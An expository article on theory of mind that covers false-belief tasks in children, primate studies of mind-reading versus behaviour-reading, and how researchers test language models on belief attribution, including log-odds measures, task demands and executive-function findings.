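# Language models seen through developmental and clinical research on theory of mind

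## Theory of mind, the false-belief task and how language models are tested

Theory of mind, which psychologists also call mentalizing, is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and other mental states to people, and to use them to predict or explain what people do. Henry Wellman's entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes it as a common-sense psychology of belief and desire. For example, someone who sees a woman searching through her purse supposes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in the purse. The explanation needs both the desire and the belief, because if she wanted the phone just as much but thought it was in the car, she would be walking to the car.

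The term "theory of mind" goes back to 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked in an article whether chimpanzees have one. Developmental psychologists then asked the same question about children. In recent years, researchers have asked it about large language models, which learn mainly from text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Most of this research concerns belief. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it can be false. People act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are false, which makes false beliefs useful to experimenters. As long as Anna is well informed, an observer can predict where she will go from the facts alone. Once she is mistaken, that method gives the wrong prediction, and the observer has to know what she believes to get it right.

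### The false-belief task

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this idea in *Beliefs about beliefs* (1983). It became famous through a story about a boy called Maxi. In the version in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), Maxi and his mother store chocolate in a blue cupboard and Maxi leaves for the playground. While he is out, his mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. Children are asked where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, although the chocolate is no longer there. Psychologists call this an unexpected-transfer or change-of-location task.

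Wimmer and Perner acted out two such stories for children aged three to nine. According to their abstract, reprinted on the *Theory of Mind* page of the PsychTable database, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4–6-year-olds and 86% of the 6–9-year-olds. A child guessing between two places would get both stories right a quarter of the time, which suggests that the youngest children were not guessing. Wellman's entry describes the same pattern in later studies, with younger children consistently naming the place where the object really is. A 2001 meta-analysis found that children in every country it covered moved from below chance to above it, typically in the preschool years.

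The 1983 stories had a second, less often retold part, in which Maxi wants either to mislead a rival about the chocolate or to tell a friend the truth. He believes it is in the blue cupboard, so he should send the friend there and the rival to the green one, where it really is. Children who had correctly said where Maxi would search also got this right 85% of the time, regardless of age. They could therefore use the belief they had attributed to him to predict another action, which takes more than remembering that people return to where they left things.

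Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith made a shorter version in 1985 for a study comparing autistic children with others. A doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. Another doll, Anne, moves the marble to her own box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks where she will look for the marble. Bloom and German (2000) call this the standard version of the task, and Leslie (1994) says children solve it at about age four.

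Perner, Susan Leekam and Wimmer introduced the unexpected-contents task in 1987, using a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets. It tests false belief without a second character who moves an object. The experimenter shows a child the closed tube and asks what is in it, and the child says Smarties. The experimenter then opens the tube to reveal something else, usually a pencil, and closes it again. The child is asked what another child, who has not looked inside, will think is in the tube, or what she herself thought was in it before it was opened. A child who cannot represent a false belief tends to answer "a pencil" to either question, even though she said "Smarties" a minute earlier. Barreau and Morton (1999), in *Pulling smarties out of a bag*, later used the task to study how children recall their own past beliefs. According to Buttelmann et al. (2014), the traditional dating of false-belief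 understanding is based on two types of test, change of location and unexpected contents.

### Control questions, true beliefs and beliefs about beliefs

A child who understands belief can still answer wrongly about Sally, because the task makes other demands. According to Bloom and German, the child must also follow the actions of two characters, realize that Sally could not have seen the object being moved, remember both where it was and where it is now, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she *should* look. Experimenters therefore add memory questions, such as "Where did Sally put the marble in the beginning?" and "Where is it now?". Wimmer and Perner found that the 4–6-year-olds who erred had forgotten where the chocolate started out in only about 20% of cases, so forgetting this cannot explain most of their errors.

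A child can also give the right answer without considering what Maxi believes, and the true-belief condition helps detect this. Here Maxi stays in the kitchen and watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer changes to the green cupboard. A child or computer program that always names the first hiding place gets every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong, scoring 50% overall. One that always names the chocolate's current location also scores 50%, but fails the false-belief stories instead. To do well in both conditions, the child or program has to base its answer on what Maxi saw, or on something in the story that correlates with it.

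Even a correct shift between the two conditions may not show an understanding of false belief. Medical Xpress (2021) reported experiments in which researchers added a red box that never held the chocolate. Asked where Maxi would look, young children avoided the box that now held the chocolate, but they chose the red box as often as the blue box, where Maxi had left the chocolate. This would make sense if they reasoned that Maxi had not seen the move and so would get it wrong. That reasoning always gives the right answer when there are only two boxes.

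All of these test first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief. Suppose Maxi looks back through the window and sees his mother put the chocolate in the green cupboard without her noticing him. Maxi now knows where the chocolate is, but his mother thinks he still believes it is in the blue cupboard. The correct answer to "Where does his mother think Maxi will look?" is blue, and a child who considers only what Maxi believes will say green. Perner and Wimmer later gave problems of this kind to children aged five to ten.

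### Where the ability might come from

Psychologists have proposed four main accounts of how children acquire a theory of mind, and many of them combine elements of several:

- On the modular account, which Leslie did much to develop, humans are born with a specialised mechanism for representing mental states. Development is then largely a matter of that mechanism maturing and of the child learning to use it.
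- On the account known as theory-theory, children form a conception of how minds work and revise it when people's behaviour contradicts it, much as scientists revise a theory.
- Simulation theorists hold that people use their own mind as the model: they imagine being in Maxi's place and see what they would then do.
- On the cultural account, children learn to think about minds from other people, above all through conversation about what someone wants, thinks or has forgotten.

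These accounts suggest different expectations for a system that learns from text. The cultural account gives such a system the best prospects, because written language is full of talk about minds. On the theory-building account, the system could also find evidence in text, but only in other people's descriptions. Simulation looks harder, because it is unclear what beliefs and desires of its own the system could use as a model. Developers do not build a theory-of-mind module into a language model, so anything with the same function would have to come from training.

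### How a language model is trained

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters. Most current models have billions of them. Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. During pretraining, the main phase of training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next in the text and changes each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. Pretraining a large model repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

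Next-token prediction might produce something like theory of mind, even though nothing in the procedure refers to beliefs. Stories often continue in ways that depend on what a character has or has not seen, and a model that captured this dependence would predict those continuations better. This is not a strong reason by itself, since simpler cues, such as which place a story mentioned last, may often predict the next word nearly as well.

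A model that has only gone through pretraining is a base model, which continues the text it is given. If a user types in a question, it may answer, but it may also produce five more questions, as on an exam sheet. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training. The open Olmo2 models show the usual steps, and *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) tested them at successive stages of training. The first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example instructions paired with good answers. The next is direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. For many recent models, developers add a phase that rewards written-out reasoning when it leads to a correct result.

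The difference matters to psychologists because a base model is closer to a learner exposed only to language. A post-trained model has also learned from judgements about which answers are good, and that training may be part of why it passes a test.

### Two ways of testing a model

One method compares the probabilities a model assigns to two completions. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used it on 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They tested the models on 12 stories in 16 versions each, 192 passages in all, which Rivière and colleagues also used. The versions differ in whether the character sees the object move, which location is mentioned first, which is mentioned last, and whether the closing words refer to belief explicitly ("John thinks the book is in the") or implicitly ("John looks for the book in the").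 Each passage mentions both locations twice, so a model cannot succeed just by favouring the more frequent word.

The researchers then read off the probability of the start location, where the character left the object, and of the end location, where it is now. The measure is the log-odds:

log-odds = log₂ [ p(start) / p(end) ]

Suppose a book has moved from a box to a basket, and the model gives "box" a probability of 0.08 and "basket" 0.02. The ratio is 4, so the base-2 log-odds are 2. A positive value means that the model gives the start location the higher probability. Rivière and colleagues score a value above zero as correct in the false-belief condition, where John missed the move, and a value of zero or below as correct in the true-belief condition, where he saw it.

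The log-odds also carry information that a count of right answers loses. A model might have log-odds of −3 when John saw the move and −1 when he did not. It would favour the basket both times and get half of the passages wrong, but its probabilities would shift in the right direction. Trott and colleagues call a model *sensitive* to a character's knowledge if its log-odds differ reliably between the two conditions, and they report this separately from accuracy. A drawback is that the measure ignores every other word. In the example, 90% of the probability lies on continuations other than "box" and "basket", and the score does not show what they are.

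The other method is to ask the model a question, as one would ask a child, and score the answer. This suits post-trained models. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that smaller models and base models struggle with the question format, so a wrong answer may reflect the format, whereas completion probabilities can still be informative. Trott and colleagues ran both methods on their instruction-tuned models. Questions also work with commercial systems whose parameters are unpublished, including the most capable ones. But Trott and colleagues argue that outsiders can hardly check whether such a system's training data included the test, and that the developer may withdraw the system before anyone has repeated the experiment.

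Training data is a particular concern for this task. Van Duijn and colleagues note that Maxi's story and its solution appear all over the internet, so a model may have learned the answer along with the story. Researchers respond by writing new stories and by giving the same stories to people. On the 192 passages, people completed the final sentence correctly about 82.7% of the time, so models should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. The best of the 41 models reached 74.5%.

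That gap does not apply to the most advanced systems, which Trott and colleagues left out. Citing studies from 2023 and 2024, Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that frontier models perform about as well as humans across different tests, judged only by their answers. They add that early claims of a spontaneously emerging theory of mind have not held up in tests designed to make the models fail.

### What transfers, and whether language is enough

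It remains unclear which of the concepts and tests that psychologists developed for humans transfer to language models. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, argued that the methods of developmental psychology can help researchers understand what representations these models use. There is a good case for this, since developmental psychologists have long studied learners who cannot explain themselves. But they designed their controls around the mistakes children make. A memory question, for example, identifies children who have forgotten where the marble was, whereas a language model has the whole passage available when it computes its answer. A model may also have read thousands of versions of the test in training, which no child has done. A test's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it claims to measure, may therefore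 differ between children and models.

The other question is whether language alone can produce a theory of mind. Trott and colleagues connect their experiments with the language exposure hypothesis, the claim that the ability arises, at least in part, from hearing or reading language. A base model comes close to learning from text alone, which no child could do. If it passes a well-controlled test, then exposure to language is enough, in principle, for the behaviour in that test. This would not show that children develop the ability the same way, and the models in these experiments have had orders of magnitude more language than most people encounter in a lifetime. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model could lack social interaction, contact with the physical world or some innate constraint, or could simply be too small.

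## Attributing beliefs or following behaviour rules: chimpanzees and language models

A chimpanzee sees a rival facing a piece of food and expects him to go for it. The chimpanzee may have inferred that the rival has seen the food and therefore knows where it is. Psychologists call this attribution of mental states mind-reading. Or the chimpanzee may have learned that animals usually approach food when their eyes are open and their bodies face it. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers to infer others' visual access* uses almost the same rule to illustrate behaviour-reading, the prediction of behaviour from observable cues without attributing a mental state. Both processes lead to the same expectation, so an experimenter who records only what the chimpanzee does next cannot tell which one it used. Researchers face the same difficulty when a language model correctly predicts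 which cupboard Maxi will look in.

### Chimpanzees competing for food

Premack and Woodruff based their 1978 article on a chimpanzee called Sarah. She watched videos of a person with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and then tended to choose the photograph that showed a solution. They concluded that she had understood what the person was trying to do. According to *The Social Brain Is Not Enough*, ten years after the article Premack still thought that chimpanzees attribute perceptions and desires, but he no longer thought that they attribute beliefs.

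Brian Hare and colleagues (2000, 2001) used a situation closer to chimpanzee life, in which a dominant and a subordinate animal compete for food. In the main experiment, as *Vicarious representation* describes it, both animals can see one piece of food, but only the subordinate can see the other. Subordinates strongly prefer the piece that the dominant cannot see. *On Deflationary Accounts of Human Action Understanding* describes a further version, in which the subordinate watches someone hide the food and later approaches it more readily if the dominant did not see it being hidden. Other researchers disputed the results, but a replication with better controls confirmed them. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello concluded in 2008 that chimpanzees have a theory of mind in a broad sense, though probably not an understanding of false beliefs.

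### The behaviour-rule argument

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, and Penn and Povinelli (2007), in *On the lack of evidence that non-human animals possess…*, are the best-known critics of this conclusion. Applied to the food competition, their argument has four premises:

1. A chimpanzee cannot observe a mental state. If it judges that the dominant has seen the food, it must infer this from something observable, such as the dominant facing the food with nothing in between.
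2. To make this inference in new situations, the chimpanzee must recognise many different scenes as instances of one pattern. Povinelli and Vonk accept that chimpanzees form such abstractions about behaviour.
3. To predict anything, the chimpanzee must also connect the mental state with an action: an animal that has seen food goes to get it.
4. Another chimpanzee could connect the pattern directly with the action, leaving out the mental state. It would make the same predictions, because the mind-reader's predictions depend on the same pattern.

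So whenever "she believes X" predicts what someone will do, a rule based on the cues used to infer X predicts it too. Povinelli and Vonk therefore hold that adding mental states does not explain any of the data better, and that more experiments of the same kind will not help settle the question.

The argument shows only that success in these experiments cannot rule out behaviour rules, not that chimpanzees follow them. It also places no limit on what counts as a rule. A contributor to the *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind"* objects that the argument's defenders can invent a suitable rule for almost any result once they know it. The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that Povinelli and Vonk's criticism also applies to the experiment they proposed as an improvement. She proposes testing whether animals look for an explanation when someone behaves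 oddly, instead of asking them to predict behaviour.

### False beliefs and the goggles test

For many years apes failed every test of false belief. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) then used a method developed for infants, which records where the subject looks before an agent acts. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watched videos of a person and an ape-like character called Kong. In one condition, the person sees Kong hide an object in one of two boxes, then leaves. While he is away, Kong moves the object to the other box and then removes it. The person comes back and reaches towards the space between the boxes. The apes looked mainly at the box where he had last seen the object.

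Each ape's score was its looking time at the box the person should wrongly search minus its looking time at the other box, divided by the total for both, so scores could range from −1 to 1. The 12 apes with data in this condition averaged 0.65, which corresponds to spending about 83% of that total on the box the person should wrongly search. The object was no longer there, so the apes could not have been following it, but they could have followed a rule that Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman had already proposed for infants, that agents search for things where they last saw them.

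*Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (Heyes, 1998) had proposed an experiment, now known as the goggles test, to separate the two explanations. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles, one it can see through and one it cannot, and then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. If the animal has never watched anyone else wear such goggles, it cannot have learned how wearers behave, so it can only use its own experience of wearing them. Chimpanzees did badly in early versions, in which they could beg from a person wearing a see-through or opaque visor or mask, or follow that person's gaze. They did better when competing for food. They tried to steal it from behind a screen they knew was opaque rather than one that looked the same but that they had seen through before.

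Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action in a false-belief test*, combined this idea with the videos. They randomly assigned 47 apes to one of two white cloth barriers that looked identical from a distance. Up close, 24 apes found that they could see through theirs and 23 found that they could not. An experimenter spent about five minutes showing each ape objects beside and behind the barrier. The next day, after a short reminder, all the apes watched the same video, in which the person hides behind such a barrier instead of leaving through the door.

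Both groups saw the same cues in the video, so a rule that used only those cues would have produced the same expectation in both. But apes that had found the barrier opaque looked more at the box where the person had last seen the object (p = 0.019), whereas the others showed no preference, as expected if they thought he knew the object was gone. The difference between the groups was also significant (p = 0.033). The evidence is not strong, because 17 of the 47 apes looked at neither box during the critical six seconds and so had no score, and the groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. Dogs did not use their own experience in this way, according to the title of the study cited above.

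Robert Lurz and other critics object to the goggles test too, pointing out that "seeing" can be described without mentioning minds, as an unobstructed line between an agent's eyes and an object. An ape might learn from its own experience only that this barrier blocks such lines, and then apply a rule it already had about how agents behave when something blocks their line of sight. Kano and colleagues accept that this is possible. Their result still counts against the simpler rule that agents search where they last saw things, because an ape using only that rule could not tell whether the person behind the barrier saw the move. The ape has to work that out from its own experience, and the remaining dispute is over whether it attributes an experience or a line of sight to that person.

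### Bonobos that point, and the argument from simplicity

*Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tests whether apes act on a partner's ignorance to help him. An assistant hid food under one of three cups while a bonobo watched. The bonobo's human partner sat opposite, behind a barrier with or without a window. Once the barrier was removed, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and asked aloud where the food was. If he found it, the bonobo got it. Three males each completed 24 trials per condition. Their odds of pointing to the food were about 3.5 times as high when the partner had not seen it hidden (confidence interval 1.5 to about 8). They also pointed sooner in that condition. Catherine Crockford, a researcher in Lyon, told Michigan Public (2025) that at least two of the three showed the effect.

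Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, suspects that the bonobos had learned which situations required pointing. Before the test and between test trials, they had many trials in which the partner saw the food hidden and handed it over without being shown where it was. They may have applied this experience to the window condition. Without the window, a bonobo that did not point got food only one time in three. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign of learning in their data, but Tauzin's explanation also includes learning before the test, both in familiarisation and in earlier dealings with people.

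Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, raise the different problem that the bonobos might have pointed because pointing tends to help, with no idea what their partner would do. Similarly, a prisoner who sees a stranger pass the window will point to the key outside without knowing what the stranger knows. An animal that represents ignorance should expect specific things, such as that an ignorant person will search for information. It should be surprised if that person finds food on the first try among 50 hiding places.

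Rules can explain each of these results, but the rules differ from task to task. Andrew Whiten's argument from simplicity starts from this difference, and Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, regard the argument as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. If five cues indicate that a rival has seen some food, and this affects four decisions, such as whether to approach, wait, hide the food or point, an animal that links every cue to every decision needs 5 × 4 = 20 rules. If all five cues instead feed into one internal state that guides all four decisions, the animal needs only 5 + 4 = 9 links. The state is an intervening variable, and "knows where the food is" is a fair description of its role. An animal with such a state should also apply a newly learned cue to all four decisions at once, without separate training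 for each.

Povinelli and Vonk deny that mental states make the explanation any simpler. A variable that stands for "has had a clear line to the food" would save just as many links, and the number of links saved doesn't show that the variable is mental. The argument from simplicity is therefore stronger against a long list of separate rules than against one abstract concept of behaviour. How much that concept differs from attributing knowledge depends partly on what one means by attributing knowledge.

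### The same rule in a language model

A language model could pass both the false-belief and the true-belief condition of Maxi's story by applying a short rule. The rule is that a character will look in the old place if he left before the object moved, and in the new place if he was there. A researcher can write stories in which this rule fails, such as one where Maxi watches through the window or his sister phones to tell him the object has moved. But a critic can then add "unless someone tells him" to the rule, just as critics of the ape experiments do.

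Language models nevertheless differ from apes in where their rules could come from. Apes have no words for mental states, so any rule they follow must come from evolution or from what they have seen and done. Models learn from text that is full of such words, and much of that text explains why people do things. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) points out that this gives a model many opportunities to pick up shortcuts. The text can even contain the rule itself, because psychologists have written it down many times. Correct use of "thinks" is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks beliefs. However, text also connects what a character thinks with many different cues and actions, and a single intervening variable is most useful under those conditions because it replaces many separate links between cues and actions.

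Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree about models partly because they mean different things by "having" a theory of mind. People observe an action A and infer a mental state M by a computation f. A model given the same A produces an answer M′ by a computation f′. "Having" a theory of mind could mean that M′ = M, so the model gives the same answers as people, or that f′ = f, so it reaches its answers in the same way. A program that looks up products in a table may give the same answers as someone who multiplies, but it does not multiply. Their other example is a robot programmed only to raise its arm to its forehead when it detects a red dot. It would pass the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a mark on its own face.

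Hu and colleagues think that most claims that models have a theory of mind rest on models giving the same answers as people, while most claims that they lack one are about how models compute those answers. The claims that they lack one often rely on altered stories. In one, earlier models expected someone to trust a "chocolate" label on a transparent bag of popcorn. People also do worse on such stories, though. Hu and colleagues prefer to compare the computations. However, psychologists disagree about what f, the computation in people, is. It may be a theory of how minds produce actions, a simulation or a fairly direct response to visible features. A model could also represent beliefs through a computation unlike any of these, so a difference between its computation, f′, and f would not mean that it was merely reading behaviour.

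### What a goggles test for models would need

The obvious text version, which uses an invented material, would measure whether a model can apply a familiar rule to a new word. One model is told that it stood behind a "drell" screen and saw a lamp on the other side, and another is told that it saw nothing. Both then read the same story, in which Anna stands behind a drell screen while Tom moves her book. "You saw nothing" implies that drell is opaque, and the model has already read a great deal about what people behind opaque screens know.

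A better version would let the model find this out by using a tool itself. A model working as a software agent could open documents with an unfamiliar viewer that leaves out some lines without warning, and discover later what was missing. A control group would use a viewer with the same name that shows every line. The researchers would then ask both groups what another agent will do after reading a document in that viewer. The instructions must not describe the defect, and the model must never see another agent use the viewer. Even so, the model would get this experience as text, and Lurz's objection would still apply, with missing lines in place of a blocked line of sight.

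Such a test would depend on the model keeping track of what it has and has not had access to. Ackerman found that this is hard for models unless they can reason in writing. He tested 28 models released since May 2024 in a text game based partly on experiments with infants and primates. Characters enter and leave a room while objects move between containers, and at the end one character must name what a container holds. The model can tell a character something, ask a character something or do nothing, and telling or asking loses it half a point. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance on any task. The most recent models matched people at judging what others knew, but none did notably better than chance at recognising that its own information might be out of date. With written reasoning, the best models were almost perfect at both.

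Ackerman also made the stories harder in two ways. When models answered without reasoning, adding events that changed nobody's knowledge had little consistent effect, but adding changes in what a character knew or believed made the models less accurate. He takes this as a sign that they track what characters know and believe. The result fits that reading, but a model that applied the rule about leaving the room would also have to reapply it at each change, so it could become less accurate too.

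### Fitting belief models to choices

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, tried to get at the computation through a long series of choices. Their participants played an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to them. The researchers then fitted several mathematical models to each player's choices:

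- In the reward-learning model, the player repeats whatever has paid well and does not represent the employer at all.
- In the first-order model, the player estimates how likely the employer is to inspect. After each round the estimate moves a fraction η of the way towards what the employer did. With η = 0.3, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after an inspection.
- In the second-order model, the player also considers how its own choice will change what the employer expects. A parameter κ sets the weight of this.

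They also ran simulations from the best-fitting model to see whether it reproduced the observed behaviour. Some language models played a second version in which they had to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Player | Best-fitting model | Worked (observed) | Worked (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Second-order | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | Second-order | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reward learning | 5% | 59% |
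| GPT-4.1, predicting first | Second-order | 47% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | Reward learning | 1% | 66% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | First-order | 40% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | Second-order | 23% | 26% |

When Gemini was not asked to predict, no learning model described its behaviour better than a fixed random strategy. The two rows for reward learning show that even the best-fitting model can describe behaviour poorly. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek almost always shirked, while the fitted model worked most of the time. The second-order model matched GPT-5's rate of working and earnings but switched between options less often (43% of rounds against 53%). The second-order model reproduced all three measures for people, and for GPT-4.1 when it was asked to predict.

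In a second game, a disguised form of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 scored higher than people against opponents at all three levels of sophistication. Its scores rose as the opponents became more sophisticated, while people's fell slightly. The model of decision-making that best described people fitted GPT-5's choices equally well until Sohail and colleagues applied a penalty for complexity, after which a different model fitted GPT-5 best. This difference may not mean that GPT-5 won by a different computation. The comparison also favoured the language models, which received a list of the last ten rounds, whereas people had to remember them and answer within seconds.

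The behaviour-rule argument applies to these fitted models too. A first-order "belief" here is a running estimate of how often the opponent does something, which a behaviour-reader could also compute. Even the second-order model uses only past choices to calculate what the opponent expects. The fits do support the claim that GPT-5's choices in the inspection game depended on how the employer was likely to react, since a model that learned only from its own rewards described those choices less well.

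## Task demands: failing or passing a test for the wrong reason

A three-year-old who says that Sally will look in Anne's box may not understand that beliefs can be false. Or she may understand this but be unable to keep her own knowledge of where the marble is out of her answer. Psychologists distinguish a learner's competence, which is the ability she has, from her performance, which is what she shows on a particular test. A task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it should measure, such as memory or understanding the question. Task demands can hide an ability, but a badly designed test can also let a learner pass without having it.

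### The case for early understanding

On Leslie's modular account, three-year-olds already have the concept of belief. Their inborn mechanism for representing mental states generates two possible beliefs for Sally, that the marble is in the basket or that it is in the box. A separate process then selects one. Because people's beliefs are usually true, this process favours the box at first, where the marble really is, and the child has to suppress that choice to answer correctly. Suppressing it takes executive function (the processes that control thought and action, chiefly inhibition, working memory and switching), which is still developing at age three.

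*Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) points to similar tasks that involve no beliefs. In one, an experimenter photographs a scene, changes the scene and asks what the photograph shows. In another, a marble lies in a box behind a screen. In front of the screen, the experimenter puts a second marble in an identical box, moves that marble to a basket, and asks where the marble behind the screen is. Three-year-olds fail both tasks. As in Sally's story, they have to set aside a more obvious answer, and they seem to find this hard even when no false belief is involved.

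Bloom and German also argue that young children show an understanding of minds in other ways. When two-year-olds wanted a parent to get a toy from a high shelf, they named it and gestured towards it more often if the parent had been absent when it was put there. But neither argument shows that three-year-olds understand false belief. A child could struggle with photographs and also lack the concept, as Bloom and German accept, so failing the task does not show which problem she has.

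### What easier tasks change

If demands hide the concept, removing them should reveal it. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, tested this on 178 studies with 591 conditions. Their main analysis used the 362 better-controlled conditions about someone else's belief. With p as the proportion of correct answers, the line that fitted them best was:

ln [ p / (1 − p) ] = −3.96 + 0.09 × age in months

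At 44 months the right-hand side is zero, so right and wrong answers are equally likely. At 56 months it is 1.08, which corresponds to odds of 2.94 to 1, or about 75% correct. Children were reliably below chance up to about 41 months and reliably above it from about 48 months.

Many details of the task made no difference. Children did equally well with puppets and real people, with hidden objects and unexpected contents, and when the question was about where Maxi would look, what he would think or what he would say. They also judged their own past beliefs no better than other people's. Four changes did help:

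| Change to the task | Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves or swaps the object to trick the character | 1.90 | 66% |
| The child makes the change herself | 1.96 | 66% |
| The experimenter states or pictures the character's belief | 1.92 | 66% |
| The object is gone when the child answers | 2.17 | 68% |

These changes helped older children as much as younger ones, and none of them brought the youngest above chance. Even a statistical combination of the most helpful versions predicted reliable success only from 40 months. Wellman and colleagues concluded that children's understanding of belief really does change during the preschool years.

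Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the meta-analysis was useful as a method but brought no theoretical progress on the mechanisms behind theory of mind. Its results are still compatible with Leslie's account. If selection improves gradually between the ages of three and five, an easier task could raise the odds of success by the same factor at every age, as the easier tasks in the meta-analysis did. His account has more difficulty explaining why young three-year-olds only reached chance. If they have the concept and nothing makes the wrong answer more tempting, they should do better than chance.

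In 2016, Peipei Setoh, Rose Scott and Renée Baillargeon suggested that very young children can still fail when the pull of reality is removed, because understanding the question and producing an answer take up too much of their capacity. They told children aged two and a half about a girl who leaves an apple in a container and whose brother takes it away while she is out. Before the test question, the children practised answering simple "where" questions by pointing to one of two pictures. They then scored above chance when asked where the girl would look for her apple. Children failed when the practice was less effective, or when the apple remained in the story at another location.

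This is the best evidence that task demands hide an early ability, and it fits reports of even earlier success in infants' looking behaviour. But the experiment does not show what the ability is, because a child who expects people to look for an object where they last put it would also pass, without attributing a belief.

### Executive function for showing or for learning

Stephanie Carlson and Louis Moses (2001) gave 107 three- and four-year-olds a set of theory-of-mind tasks and a set of inhibition tasks, such as saying "night" to a picture of the sun. The scores correlated at 0.66, and a relation remained after the researchers controlled for age and verbal ability. Devine and Hughes, in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, later combined 102 studies of 9,994 children aged three to six. They found a moderate association that was similar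 across cultures and largely consistent across executive tasks.

Two accounts could explain this association. On the expression account, children already understand that beliefs can be false, but need executive function during the test to hold back their own knowledge of the situation and show that understanding. On the acquisition account, they need executive function earlier, to develop the understanding. For example, a child who cannot set her own view aside may not notice when her father acts on a different one, and so may miss evidence that beliefs can be false.

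On the expression account, executive function only helps children show an understanding of belief they already have. If so, its correlation with false-belief performance should shrink in tasks that require less inhibition. Perner, Lang and Kloo, in *Theory of Mind and Self-Control*, tested 56 children aged three to six on two versions of the false-belief task. In the usual version, children predicted what a character with a false belief would do. In the other, they explained why a character had acted on a false belief, which many researchers thought made no comparable executive demands. The executive task, sorting cards by one feature and then switching to another, correlated at 0.65 with both prediction and explanation. This result counts against the expression account if explaining really is less demanding.

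Sabbagh, Xu and colleagues (2006), in *The Development of Executive Functioning and Theory of Mind*, compared 109 preschoolers in Beijing with 107 in the United States. The Chinese children did better on every executive measure but were not similarly ahead in theory of mind. If weak executive function were all that stopped children from showing what they know, the Beijing children should have been ahead in both. Within each country, however, children with better executive function tended to have better theory of mind. Both findings make sense if executive function helps children learn about beliefs but isn't enough without relevant experience, which may have differed between the two groups.

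Language is one possible source of that experience. In *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, de Villiers and de Villiers (2025) followed 258 children, most from low-income families, through about half a year of preschool. They measured inhibition with a game in which children obey a nice bird but ignore a naughty dragon. After accounting for age, gender, the teaching programme and earlier false-belief scores, inhibition at the end of the year explained another 0.9% of the differences in false-belief scores. Adding language measures after inhibition explained a further 12.7%. Inhibition at the start of the year explained more than inhibition at the end, adding 3.0%, but still less than language, which added 7.1%.

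These figures probably understate the role of inhibition. By the end of the year most children got full marks in the bird-and-dragon game, so it could no longer distinguish between them. de Villiers and de Villiers had planned to combine it with a second inhibition task, but the two barely correlated. The strongest language predictor at that point was a test that may also require inhibition. Children heard that a woman said there was a bug in her cereal, although it was really a raisin, and had to report what she said. de Villiers and de Villiers also cite a study in which preschoolers who started with better executive skills gained most from training on such sentences. That supports a role for executive function in learning, beyond any help it gives during the test.

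### Passing without understanding belief

Some children who pass the false-belief task may do so for the wrong reason. William Fabricius and colleagues found that many four- and five-year-olds who pass it fail the matching true-belief task, which three-year-olds usually pass by naming the object's real location. If Maxi sees his mother move the chocolate, goes out and comes back, the older children who fail say he will look in the empty cupboard. Fabricius thinks they reason that Maxi cannot see the chocolate when he returns, so he does not know where it is and will look in the wrong place. This reasoning gives the right answer in the usual false-belief story, and the experiments with a third, red box also suggested that children use it.

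If Fabricius is right, the 2001 meta-analysis does not show when children understand belief. Wellman and colleagues report that 98% of the conditions offered only two possible answers, so the rise in correct answers around age four could mean that children have started using this simpler rule. But children of all ages did better when the object was gone, which fits the rule badly. If the chocolate has been eaten, Maxi will be wrong wherever he looks, so the rule gives no reason to choose one cupboard over the other. This finding is not conclusive, because those conditions also included empty boxes, where the rule can still give the right answer.

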